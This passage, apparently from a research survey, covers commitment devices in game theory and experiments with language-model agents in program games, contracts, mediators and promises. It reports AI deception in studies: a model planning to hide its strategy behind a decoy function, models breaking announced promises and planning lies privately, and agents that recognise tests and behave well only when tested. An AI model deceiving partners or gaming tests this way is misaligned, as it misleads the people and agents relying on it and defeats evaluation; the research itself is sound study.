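Players can also commit by instructing a delegate to play for them, but the instructions may be secret. If both players in the example game keep their instructions secret, neither delegate can respond to the other's instructions, so each player does best by telling their delegate to defect.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts with delegates generally can't serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the delegate, and that the player and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail, in which case terms included for another reason, such as sharing risk, may also commit the delegate credibly. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also described cases where secret delegation helps. Its value depends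 on factors such as whether the delegate receives incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show how the act of hiring a delegate can itself be informative. In their example, player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept the low offer when playing in person, but can instead hire a delegate on a "tough" contract, which rewards refusing a low offer, or on a "weak" one, which rewards accepting any offer.

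Player 1 sees whether player 2 has hired a delegate, but not the contract. If player 1 thinks the contract is tough with probability *p*, a low offer is worth 5(1 − *p*) and a high one is worth 1. Player 1 therefore makes the high offer if *p* is at least 4/5. In some equilibria player 1 expects a weak contract and player 2 doesn't hire anyone, and in others player 2 hires a tough delegate. Koçkesen and Ok find the latter more reasonable, because nobody would pay a delegate to do what they would have done themselves.

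People don't always reason this way. In an experiment with a similar bargaining game, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders who used a delegate unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept tough offers. Players may also lie about whether they have delegated. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could hand the decision to a third party, but responders couldn't check whether they had. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

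### What others can see of an AI agent

An AI agent usually consists of a model, a prompt and ordinary code that connects the model to tools. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers set during training. Duclaux and colleagues note that in practice agents often have only partial access to one another. An agent may be able to question another model without seeing its weights, or may know little more than that the model belongs to the same model family or comes from the same company.

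Knowing the model family is not enough if operators can write private prompts. If one prompt makes the model cooperate and another makes it defect, each operator can switch between them undetected, so the players are back in the base game. Knowing the family would help only if training made the model cooperate with other models in its family whatever the prompt.

Seeing a model's weights gives only limited evidence of what an agent will do. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it, but they don't contain a readable rule like "if the texts match, cooperate", and it is hard to prove what a large network will do. The copy may also behave differently from the agent, because the operator may use a different prompt or different tools.

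A prompt doesn't fix what the model will do, even though it looks like a promise. A model may misunderstand an instruction to cooperate with cooperative agents, ignore it or follow a contradictory instruction that arrives later. Reading the prompt therefore gives evidence about the agent's behaviour, with its own error rates.

A player can also test the other's agent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if the player sees only how the other's program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs. Tests can deter opportunism only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

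Suppose a disguised defector in the example game recognises each test with probability 90%, independently of the others, and cooperates whenever it does. It passes seven tests with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which is just low enough to sustain cooperation if honest agents always pass. If the defector recognises 99% of tests, sustaining cooperation takes 69 tests, and if it recognises every test, no number is enough.

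Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single test shows only one possible response. An agent that defects 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. This matters less than deliberate deception, since the other player loses only 0.03 per game on average. Observers can also estimate the defection rate by sampling repeatedly. Researchers similarly assume in security games that an attacker watches a defender's random choices many times before acting. Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies what happens when the attacker can observe only some aspects of those choices.

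Attestation, the evidence that trusted hardware gives of the code it is running, can show that an agent has changed even to someone who cannot understand how the agent works. It includes a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the files it covers. If the fingerprint covers the weights, prompt and connecting code, two agents can apply the text-matching rule to their fingerprints without understanding each other. But because the rule requires an exact match, a routine software update to one agent would make both defect. If the fingerprint covers only the weights, an operator can still change the prompt unseen.

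Without trusted hardware, a checker who has the weights and the prompt can rerun the model and compare the results. Since the model's choices are partly random, the checker also needs the random numbers from the original run. Small rounding differences between machines can still change the output, so the checker has to tolerate some discrepancies. Tolerating more of them reduces the risk of rejecting honest operators but can let more substitutions through.

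None of these checks shows how hard an agent worked, which a contract may depend on. An agent that does its best can still fail, so a failed task doesn't prove that it held back. A court in the example game might have to infer defection from failed tasks. If defectors failed 90% of the time and cooperators 84%, the payment for failure would have to be at least 2/0.06, or about 33, while a lone defector earns only 4.

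## What does it cost to decline, and does the order of moves matter?

A player loses nothing by declining to commit in the example game, but that changes if each player has a third action, harm. If only one player harms, that player gets −1 and the other gets −3, whichever of the other two actions the other player takes. If both harm, both get −4.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 harms |
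|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 harms | −1, −3 | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Without commitments, neither player harms the other, because defecting always yields at least 1 more than harming. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and each player still gets 0. But each player's minmax payoff falls from 0 to −3, because the other can now hold them to that.

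### A threat against those who stay out

Suppose the divorcing spouses play this game and can hire two new kinds of lawyer. A meek lawyer always cooperates. A ruthless lawyer defects against a meek one and harms everybody else, including a spouse who appears without a lawyer. If player 1 hires the meek lawyer and player 2 the ruthless one, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 4. Player 1 would get −3 or less from any other choice, because the ruthless lawyer would harm them, and player 2 already has the highest payoff in the table. These choices are therefore an equilibrium, although player 1 would be better off if there were no lawyers.

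This arrangement is voluntary by Kalai and colleagues' definition, because either spouse may use a neutral device and the ruthless lawyer treats everyone who does so alike. A program can contain the same threat, and so can a mediator that plays harm for anyone who delegates alone. Some equilibria are bad for both players. For example, they could agree that player 2 harms and player 1 defects, which gives player 1 −3 and player 2 −1. Neither would gain by departing from this plan, because a player who did would get at most −3.

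If a contract needs everyone's consent, player 1 would never sign one that leaves them with −1. Refusing returns the players to the game without commitments, where player 2 has no reason to harm anyone and player 1 gets 0. Even a sole proposer who keeps the whole gain from cooperating must leave the other player with 0.

"Voluntary" therefore has two meanings. It can mean that nobody has to commit, though others may punish those who don't. It can also mean that a player who refuses is no worse off than if nobody could commit. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, describe a rule of the second kind, under which the contracts are void if the players don't agree, and everyone may then choose any action in the original game.

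Player 1's loss comes from the threat, not from the use of lawyers. If the ruthless lawyer had to defect against a spouse who appears in person, player 1 could appear in person and get 0. Two flexible lawyers would still reach mutual cooperation, because defection is enough to deter either spouse from giving up their lawyer. A designer could therefore require every device to respond to a neutral device with an action from an equilibrium of the base game. In this game, that rule would eliminate only the outcomes that leave someone with less than 0.

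Unanimity also protects a player only from threats inside the contract. Suppose player 2 has separately promised to pay an outsider 2 if player 2 does not harm a player who refuses to sign. If player 1 refuses, player 2 gets −2 by defecting and −1 by harming, so player 2 harms player 1. Player 1 would then get −3 by refusing, and so would accept a contract worth −1.

### When a player may leave

The point at which a player can decline also matters. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, players hear their recommendations and then decide whether to follow them. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, considered a wider class of arrangements, which includes what game theorists now call *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must accept or reject a plan before hearing what it tells them to do.

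*Correlated optimin* (2026) sets out the two definitions side by side. Let *a* be the action recommended to a player, *b* any alternative, and *s* the actions recommended to the others. In a correlated equilibrium, for every *a* the player might hear,

E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *a*] ≥ E[*u*(*b*, *s*) | *a*],

where E is the player's average payoff given what they have heard. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] ≥ E[*u*(*b*, *s*)], averaged over all recommendations.

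In *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020) tested whether people would accept such a plan, using a game from Moulin and Vial. The game's actions are labelled X, Y and Z here.

| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y | Player 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: X | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1: Y | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Z | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose X. A lottery that picks X for both, Y for both or Z for both, with equal probability, would give each player 3⅓ on average. But if player 2 is told to choose Y, they can get 4 by choosing X instead of 2, so the lottery works only if players can't leave after hearing the result. If player 1 has to decide beforehand whether to join, staying out and choosing X yields (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2⅔ on average, which is less than 3⅓.

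Most participants nevertheless rejected the lottery and played X. When they chose between a similar lottery and a certain 3, with no other player involved, they took the lottery. Georgalos and colleagues explain this mainly by the risk that the other player refuses. If player 1 accepts and player 2 stays out and plays X, player 1 gets (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1⅔ instead of 3. A player who accepts alone therefore loses 1⅓, while one who refuses alone loses only ⅔.

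Binding players before they hear a recommendation can help even where Aumann's correlated equilibrium can't. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, found this in a class of games that includes contributions to a public good and competition between two firms choosing quantities. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that without binding, the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium if players share the same initial beliefs and it is common knowledge that they all maximise their expected payoffs.

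In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the other players follow the plan even if someone stays out, so there is no threat against declining. It therefore can't produce mutual cooperation in the example game, where a player who stayed out and defected would get 4. In the game with fighting options, the fair lottery gives each player 5, but a player who stayed out and always fought would get 10 half the time and 2 on average otherwise, for an overall average of 6. Sustaining either outcome requires a device or mediator that responds to a refusal.

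Players may also learn something about themselves before they decide. Suppose player 1's cost of contributing in the example game is equally likely to be 5 or 8, and only player 1 will learn which. A contract that obliges both players to contribute gives player 1 either 2 or −1. Signing before learning the cost is worth ½ on average, but player 1 would refuse after learning that the cost is 8. DiGiovanni and Clifton let players choose their devices after they learn such facts. An equilibrium must then give each player, whatever they have learned, at least what they could get while the others punished them. If player 2 could punish a refusal with a payoff worse than −1, player 1 would accept −1 even after learning that the cost was 8.

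DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices can also share private information selectively. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but it refuses because they would also discover its weak point, and the war may go ahead. With a conditional device, the country could reveal its strength only to an opponent whose device rules out exploiting the weak point. Punishment also relies on secrecy, because a player who knew the others' private information might be able to avoid the worst punishments.

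### Committing in turn

Program games, commitment-device games and Jackson and Wilkie's payment offers all assume that players commit at the same time. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies what happens if they commit in turn. Its base games are trees in which players move one after another and see all earlier moves. A mediator who knows the tree but not the payoffs goes through the decision points in a fixed order and asks the player who moves at each one whether they want to commit to an action there in advance. Each commitment is optional, unconditional, irreversible and visible to everyone.

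One of their games shows why the order matters. Player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks between (1, 4) and (3, 3) on the left, or between (0, 0) and (2, 2) on the right. Without commitments, player 2 would pick (1, 4) on the left and (2, 2) on the right, so player 1 goes right and both get 2. If the mediator asks player 1 first, player 1 commits to going right, because if player 1 declined, player 2 would commit to (1, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, leaving player 1 with 1. Both still get 2, although both would prefer (3, 3).

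If the mediator asks player 2 first, player 2 makes exactly those two commitments, and the result is (1, 4). This is efficient, meaning no other outcome is better for both players. Arieli and colleagues prove that every two-player game has an efficient result if the mediator finishes each branch before starting the next and asks about each decision point only after all those below it. The result need not be fair. Player 1 gets 1 here, but would have had 2 if nobody could commit. As with the ruthless lawyer, the loss comes from a threat, this time to choose (0, 0).

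The proof uses a property of two-player games. Suppose the last player to commit can choose some outcomes directly, and we replace one of these with an outcome that both players prefer to the game's current result. The game's new result then gives both players at least as much as the replacement would. With four players this can fail. In one example, players 1 and 2 will bring about an outcome worth 4 to everyone except player 3, who gets −3, unless player 3 can threaten player 4 with something worse. Player 3 must first choose whether another branch will be worth 3 or 1 to everyone. If it is worth 3, player 1 would take it rather than let player 3 carry out the threat, so the threat doesn't deter player 4. If it is worth 1, the threat works and player 4 gives in. Player 3 therefore chooses 1, and everyone gets 1 instead of 3.

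Arieli and colleagues constructed a four-player game tree in which no order of commitment guarantees an efficient outcome for every set of payoffs. They left the three-player case open. For trees in which each player in turn can either end the game or pass, they found an order that guarantees efficiency for any number of players.

Simultaneous commitments of this unconditional kind can fail even with two players. In another example, player 1 can stop at (1, 1) or continue. Player 2 can then stop at (0, 3) or continue, after which player 1 chooses between (3, 0) and (2, 2). Player 2 must expect player 1 to choose (2, 2) for the players to reach it. But if player 2 commits to continuing, player 1 does better by leaving the last choice open and taking 3, so the only equilibrium result is (1, 1). If player 1 instead commits first to choosing (2, 2) at the end, player 2 sees this and commits to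 continuing. Tennenholtz's programs don't need this sequence because each can respond to the other's text.

*Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) shows that any number of players can reach an efficient outcome if a single refusal cancels everyone's commitments. In each round, the players announce commitments in turn and then vote, and the commitments bind only if all accept. Otherwise, the next round begins, and if the last vote also fails, they play without commitments. In the example game, one round is enough. If player 1 proposes to cooperate, player 2 could propose to defect, but player 1 would vote against this and both would get 0. Player 2 therefore proposes to cooperate too.

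Extra rounds help in more complicated games because any player can reject the first proposal and get the payoff from a shorter negotiation. An additional round therefore never lowers anyone's payoff, and Xiong shows that it raises payoffs as long as the outcome is still inefficient. Payoffs can't rise forever, so enough rounds lead to an efficient outcome. Xiong compares this to the eighteen rounds of talks before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The ruthless lawyer's plan would fail under this procedure because player 1 would vote against it.

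### Payment offers in turn

Yamada found in *Alternate contracts for side payments* that taking turns can also help players whose payment offers need no signature. In the example game, simultaneous offers rule out mutual cooperation because each player can secure almost 3 and the total is only 4.

If player 1 instead announces first, player 2 can still cancel player 1's offers, but player 1 can no longer respond. So only player 2 has to end up with 3. Player 1 promises to pay player 2 1 if both cooperate and 3 if player 1 defects alone. Player 2 then promises to pay 1.1 if player 2 defects alone. If both cooperate, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. Neither gains by defecting, since player 1 would still get 1 and player 2 would get 2.9. The outcome is efficient, but the player who commits last gets most of the gain.

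*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) compares games in which one player alone promises payments, both promise at once, or either player promises first. When one player goes first, that promise is still binding after the other player has made theirs.

### The commitment race

Moving first is better if a later player can't cancel an earlier commitment. Suppose player 1 visibly commits to cooperating slightly more than one time in three if player 2 cooperates, and to defecting otherwise. Player 2 then gets slightly more than 0 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so player 2 cooperates and player 1 gets almost 3⅓. If player 1 can also harm player 2, player 1 can commit to defecting if player 2 cooperates and to harming player 2 otherwise. Player 2 then gets −1 by cooperating and −3 by refusing, so player 2 cooperates and player 1 gets 4.

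*Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) shows that a player with a smart contract is in the same position as a leader whose choice the follower can see. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) calls a game resilient if its equilibrium is the same whatever the order of the players' contracts. In a game that isn't resilient, some player can use a contract to gain or to make others worse off.

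Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the advantage of committing first gives players a reason to bind themselves as soon as possible, before they have thought carefully. The argument concerns players who look only at the consequences of their actions, so they make threats if they expect the victim to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. The order of moves depends on which player learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose, not on clock time.

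The danger is that both players commit before either learns what the other did. If both players in the harm version adopt player 1's threat, neither cooperates, so both harm and get −4. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives a similar example. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each learns of the other's demand too late. Good intentions may not prevent such conflicts. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish unfair demands but have slightly different ideas of fairness, and so end up at war.

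A threat is worth making only if enough people give in to it. In the harm version, a threat yields 4 against someone who gives in and −1 against someone who defects regardless. Threatening is therefore better than mutual defection, worth 0, if more than one opponent in five gives in, and better than mutual cooperation, worth 2, if more than three in five do. A player can also discourage excessive demands by sometimes refusing them. Someone who considers half of a resource fair could accept a demand for 60% slightly less than five times in six. The other side would then expect less than 50% from that demand and would do better to ask for half.

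This works on an opponent who knows about the policy before making a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's side replies, in the discussion of its agenda, that the opponent may have committed while expecting a different policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, adds that conditional commitments don't remove the problem, because players still have a reason to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's.

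*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that players need not hurry to commit, as long as they don't look at each other's commitments before making their own. Their demands may then overlap slightly, but they can make the punishment proportionate. Suppose both demand 51%, and each destroys enough to hold the other to 49%, minus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both then end up with 47%. The essay's author later found a possible flaw. A player might gain by exempting from punishment any opponent who had committed without knowing about the exemption, and rigid demands would then be advantageous again.

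DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*) try to make clashes less harmful instead of preventing them. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting between two people. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own person's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way.

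A renegotiation program works out what both programs would do by default. If the result is inefficient and the other program is also willing to renegotiate, it proposes an improvement, which takes effect if the two proposals match. If both assistants propose the third slot whenever they clash, each person gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that everyone takes part in the program game, and show that players with reasonable beliefs about each other would then want to use such programs. Another difficulty, described in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, is that players may demand more if they expect clashes to do them little harm.

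### Making commitments simultaneous

The simplest protection against a race in these models is to have both players commit before either can see the other's choice. Tennenholtz's shared computer can do this by accepting both programs before opening either. On a public blockchain, by contrast, anyone can read a contract once it appears, so a player who waits can respond to it.

Without a trusted party, the players can use cryptography to commit to their programs. Each player adds a long random number to their program and publishes a fingerprint of the result. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the program, and the random number stops the opponent from finding it by trying likely programs. Once both fingerprints are public, the players reveal their programs and random numbers. Anyone can check that these match the fingerprints, so neither player can change their program after seeing the other's.

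The player who reveals last can refuse to reveal. In the game with fighting options, if the trend setter reveals their number first, the copier can work out who has won the lottery. A copier who has lost can then withhold their own number, so that both players fight and get 2 each on average. The copier therefore expects 6, from 10 half the time and 2 the other half, while the trend setter expects only 1. The trend setter could get 2 by fighting from the start, so they won't take part. A deposit of at least 2, which a player loses by not revealing, would remove the copier's reason to withhold.

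Sealing also doesn't stop players from revealing their own commitments. In the harm version, a player with a threat would rather show it to the other player before that player has submitted anything. The organisers could cancel any commitment its owner reveals early, but they can't stop a player from making the same threat by some other binding means.

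## How do learning agents and language models use these devices?

When researchers test commitment devices on AI agents, the software that runs the game usually enforces every commitment. The experiments therefore don't test enforcement, but they can show whether agents are able and willing to use a device that works. Ivanov and colleagues studied mediators this way, and Christoffersen and colleagues studied contracts, both with agents that learn from rewards. More recent experiments use language models, which can read a device's rules in ordinary words and write their own programs.

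### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs for a program game. They first tested whether models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was relying mostly on the code's logic. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

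Errors of this size would not threaten cooperation in the example game, where programs can misread each other quite badly and still cooperate. But the people who wrote the library's strategies had no reason to disguise them. A program's behavior is also easier to predict against a fixed opponent than against one that is reading the program too.

In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played each other over ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, each copy described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds. While running, a program could read its opponent's current code. Before writing its next program, each copy saw the opponent's last one and the results so far.

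The models played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for each coin it picks up, of either colour, and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Collecting only one's own colour counts as cooperating. The prompts told each player to maximise its score, and some also told it either to cooperate where possible and avoid deception, or that it could deceive.

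All three types of player scored best against cooperative players. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do substantially better than the others. Programs read the opponent's code mostly in the first meta-round. After that, the models studied the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one to suit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves rather than its code. Much of the cooperation in that game probably came from repetition, as it would have without shared code.

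One deceptive player in the Coin Game worked out that its opponent followed a simple greedy rule. Its written plan was to predict the opponent's next step, choose the best reply, and hide this method behind an unused function that looked like a greedy rule. The program it submitted contains the prediction but not the decoy function, so the opponent could read the whole method. The program also ignores the opponent's current code and assumes the opponent will use the same rule again.

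Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the players who simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

They also tested a looser version of the text-matching program. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code, and it could not coordinate the two programs in a pair. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. Exact matching would have made them all defect. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive, which could produce similar figures. A game played only once would show how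 much the comparison itself contributed.

All of this assumed perfect execution and full visibility, and every player had to submit a program. The experiments tested whether models can understand and write such programs, and how they use them.

### Rewriting a program to suit the opponent

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, built on the same assumptions but started from a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent's strategy is usually a neural network with millions of parameters that other agents cannot interpret. They replaced the network with source code. A language model reads the opponent's program and rewrites its own as the best response, guided by scores from play and automatic checks that the code runs.

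This method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so the experiments did not test whether a commitment holds when a player would gain by breaking it.

The method could fail in the example game. If both models start with FairBot, one may switch to the simpler program that always cooperates, and the other will then switch to defecting. A pair of text-matching programs doesn't have this weakness.

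### Committing without showing a strategy

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* offers a device that lets agents keep their code and rules private. At each step, every agent announces the action it proposes to take. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to them. If all commit, the software carries out the proposed actions. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely.

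In the example game, this works like a document that binds the players only if both sign it, except that each player proposes their own action. If player 2 proposes to defect, player 1 can decline and get 0 rather than −1. The paper proves that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and the best one for both players.

Agents that learn by trial and error may still not learn to cooperate. A proposal to cooperate earns nothing unless the other agent accepts, and ordinary learning methods treat other agents as part of the environment. The paper's method calculates how changing an agent's proposals would affect the others' decisions to commit, and how those decisions would affect the agent's own reward. Agents that cannot see each other's decision rules estimate them. In one-off, repeated and longer sequential games, these agents did better than agents trained with contracts, with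 a mediator or without commitments.

The researchers assumed enforcement and visible proposals. They tested whether selfish agents who are free to decline would learn to propose and accept plans that benefit them all.

### Four devices compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language models with several devices in turn. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which selfish play hurts everyone, with instructions to maximise their own points.

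In the repetition condition, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the reputation condition, players met new partners and saw those partners' recent actions. For mediators and contracts, each model designed a proposal, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect. Players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

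The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Device | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: the partner's record | 0.32 | not measured |
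| Reputation: also the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support cooperation in these games, so the differences must come from how the models used these devices. Selection helped repetition most, although nobody enforces anything in a repeated game.

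Reputation worked badly. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and extra information about earlier partners made the results worse. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well.

Contracts raised the total payoff, but the models did not share it equally. The two versions of Gemini averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than a player gets from mutual cooperation, because contracts can move payoffs from one player to another. GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and Claude averaged 0.56. Claude's results varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too generous to players who defected.

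### Promises that nobody enforces

Other experiments remove enforcement altogether. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a certain action, showed them what the other players had announced, and asked what they would really do. Across six games, each played once, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. Most models broke between 54% and 68% of their promises, but Qwen3-30B broke only 29%.

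This does not show that the models are unusually dishonest, because the researchers wrote the promises, told the models to maximise their payoff and attached no penalty to breaking a promise. A player in the position Schelling describes would break such a promise too. Some of the broken promises also harmed nobody. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, compared with 38% when the gain came at the group's expense.

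Most models usually broke their promises without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. The researchers think this suggests the models pursued payoffs without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own promises. Groups of five played ten rounds of similar games, and in each round every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10% to 99%. Where models broke promises most often, their private plans had usually described the deception beforehand.

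An average rate can therefore mislead anyone who relies on a promise. Suppose player 1 moves first in the example game, and player 2 promises to match. If player 2 keeps the promise with probability *q* and otherwise defects, player 1 expects 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so player 1 should cooperate if *q* is above ⅓. The expected payoff from cooperating would be 0.30 if player 2 kept 43.4% of promises, the average in the first study, but −0.90 if player 2 kept only 3.3%, as GPT-5.2 did in its worst game.

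That game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five friends split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gains 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gains 2. If only one friend orders the expensive dish, that friend gains 6.8.

Groups of Llama models broke their promises in this game as often as groups of GPT-5.2 did. The Llama models announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning nearly 3 each, while the GPT-5.2 models did the opposite and earned 2 each. In mixed groups, when the other models announced the cheap dish, Llama ordered it and the others ordered the expensive one. A single Llama among four Claude models earned 0.02, while each Claude earned 2.62.

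When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and then defecting by ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still defected but announced the expensive dish truthfully. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, though their payoffs stayed at 2.

Two studies of everyday assistants describe other ways a promise can fail. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents that promise things they cannot do. For example, an assistant that cannot start a conversation might promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Such a promise fails even if the assistant has no incentive to break it.

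*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in a scripted workplace chat where several people could tell them to drop a promise. Only the person the agent made the promise to should be able to release it. Larger models and models that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the right person had released them. Giving the models the rule stopped them from deferring too readily, although they also needed an accurate record of who had released what. In the contract models, a promise owed to player 2 is fairly safe because player 2 would want payment to cancel it, but that protection disappears if a bystander can cancel the promise by asking.

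### Misunderstanding or refusal?

A model may fail to cooperate because it misunderstands the device or because it prefers not to. In the games without a device, the evidence suggests that models preferred not to. All but one of the models Tewolde and colleagues tested defected almost every time, which is the best way to maximise points. The exception was GPT-4o, an older model that cooperated about half the time in most games.

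The stag hunt helps to separate the two explanations. Two hunters can catch a stag together or something smaller alone, and each does best by hunting the stag if the other does, so neither is tempted to defect. Repetition, reputation and mediators all helped GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to choose the stag, but contracts did not, probably because they were too complicated for the models.

Models also varied in how well they designed devices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trusting an investment partner, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, partly because GPT-4o designed weak mediators. But a group needs only one good proposal, and in most games at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. Players accepted the winning contracts even more often.

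Some failures fit neither explanation. GPT-4o sometimes understood the device, had no objection to it and reasoned correctly that delegating was its best choice, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Tewolde and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons the players gave, and it almost never found a misunderstanding of the rules. But that category covers only confusion that a player expresses, so a model that confidently misreads a contract would not count.

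Models can also appear to behave well because they misunderstand a game. In the first promise-keeping study, models often kept a promise when breaking it would have benefited them without harming the group. This happened mostly in games with numerical choices, where finding the better action takes some calculation, so the models may have kept their word only because they missed that action.

### From small games to deployed agents

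Even within these studies, results differed between games. Cooperative programs could survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Coin Game, and GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises varied more than sixfold. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that their games have only two players, who each see all of the other's code.

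The games are also simpler than real negotiations. Their rules list every action and its payoff to each player, so a contract can attach a payment to an action. An agent negotiating a real purchase has to find out what the other side wants and define what counts as defecting. It also acts for someone whose instructions may go beyond "maximise your points", which could make it more or less cooperative.

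Models' trouble understanding devices will probably matter less over time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, struggled most with mediators, and all the models in these studies have stronger successors. There is less reason to expect models to become more likely to keep unenforced promises. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises in the first study, and newer models defected more consistently than GPT-4o without a device.

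None of these experiments gave an agent a device that might fail, so they don't show whether a model would notice that a mediator could have taken a bribe, or how it would respond. In the example game, a player should stop delegating once the chance that the other player has bribed the mediator exceeds two-thirds, and researchers could test whether agents do this.
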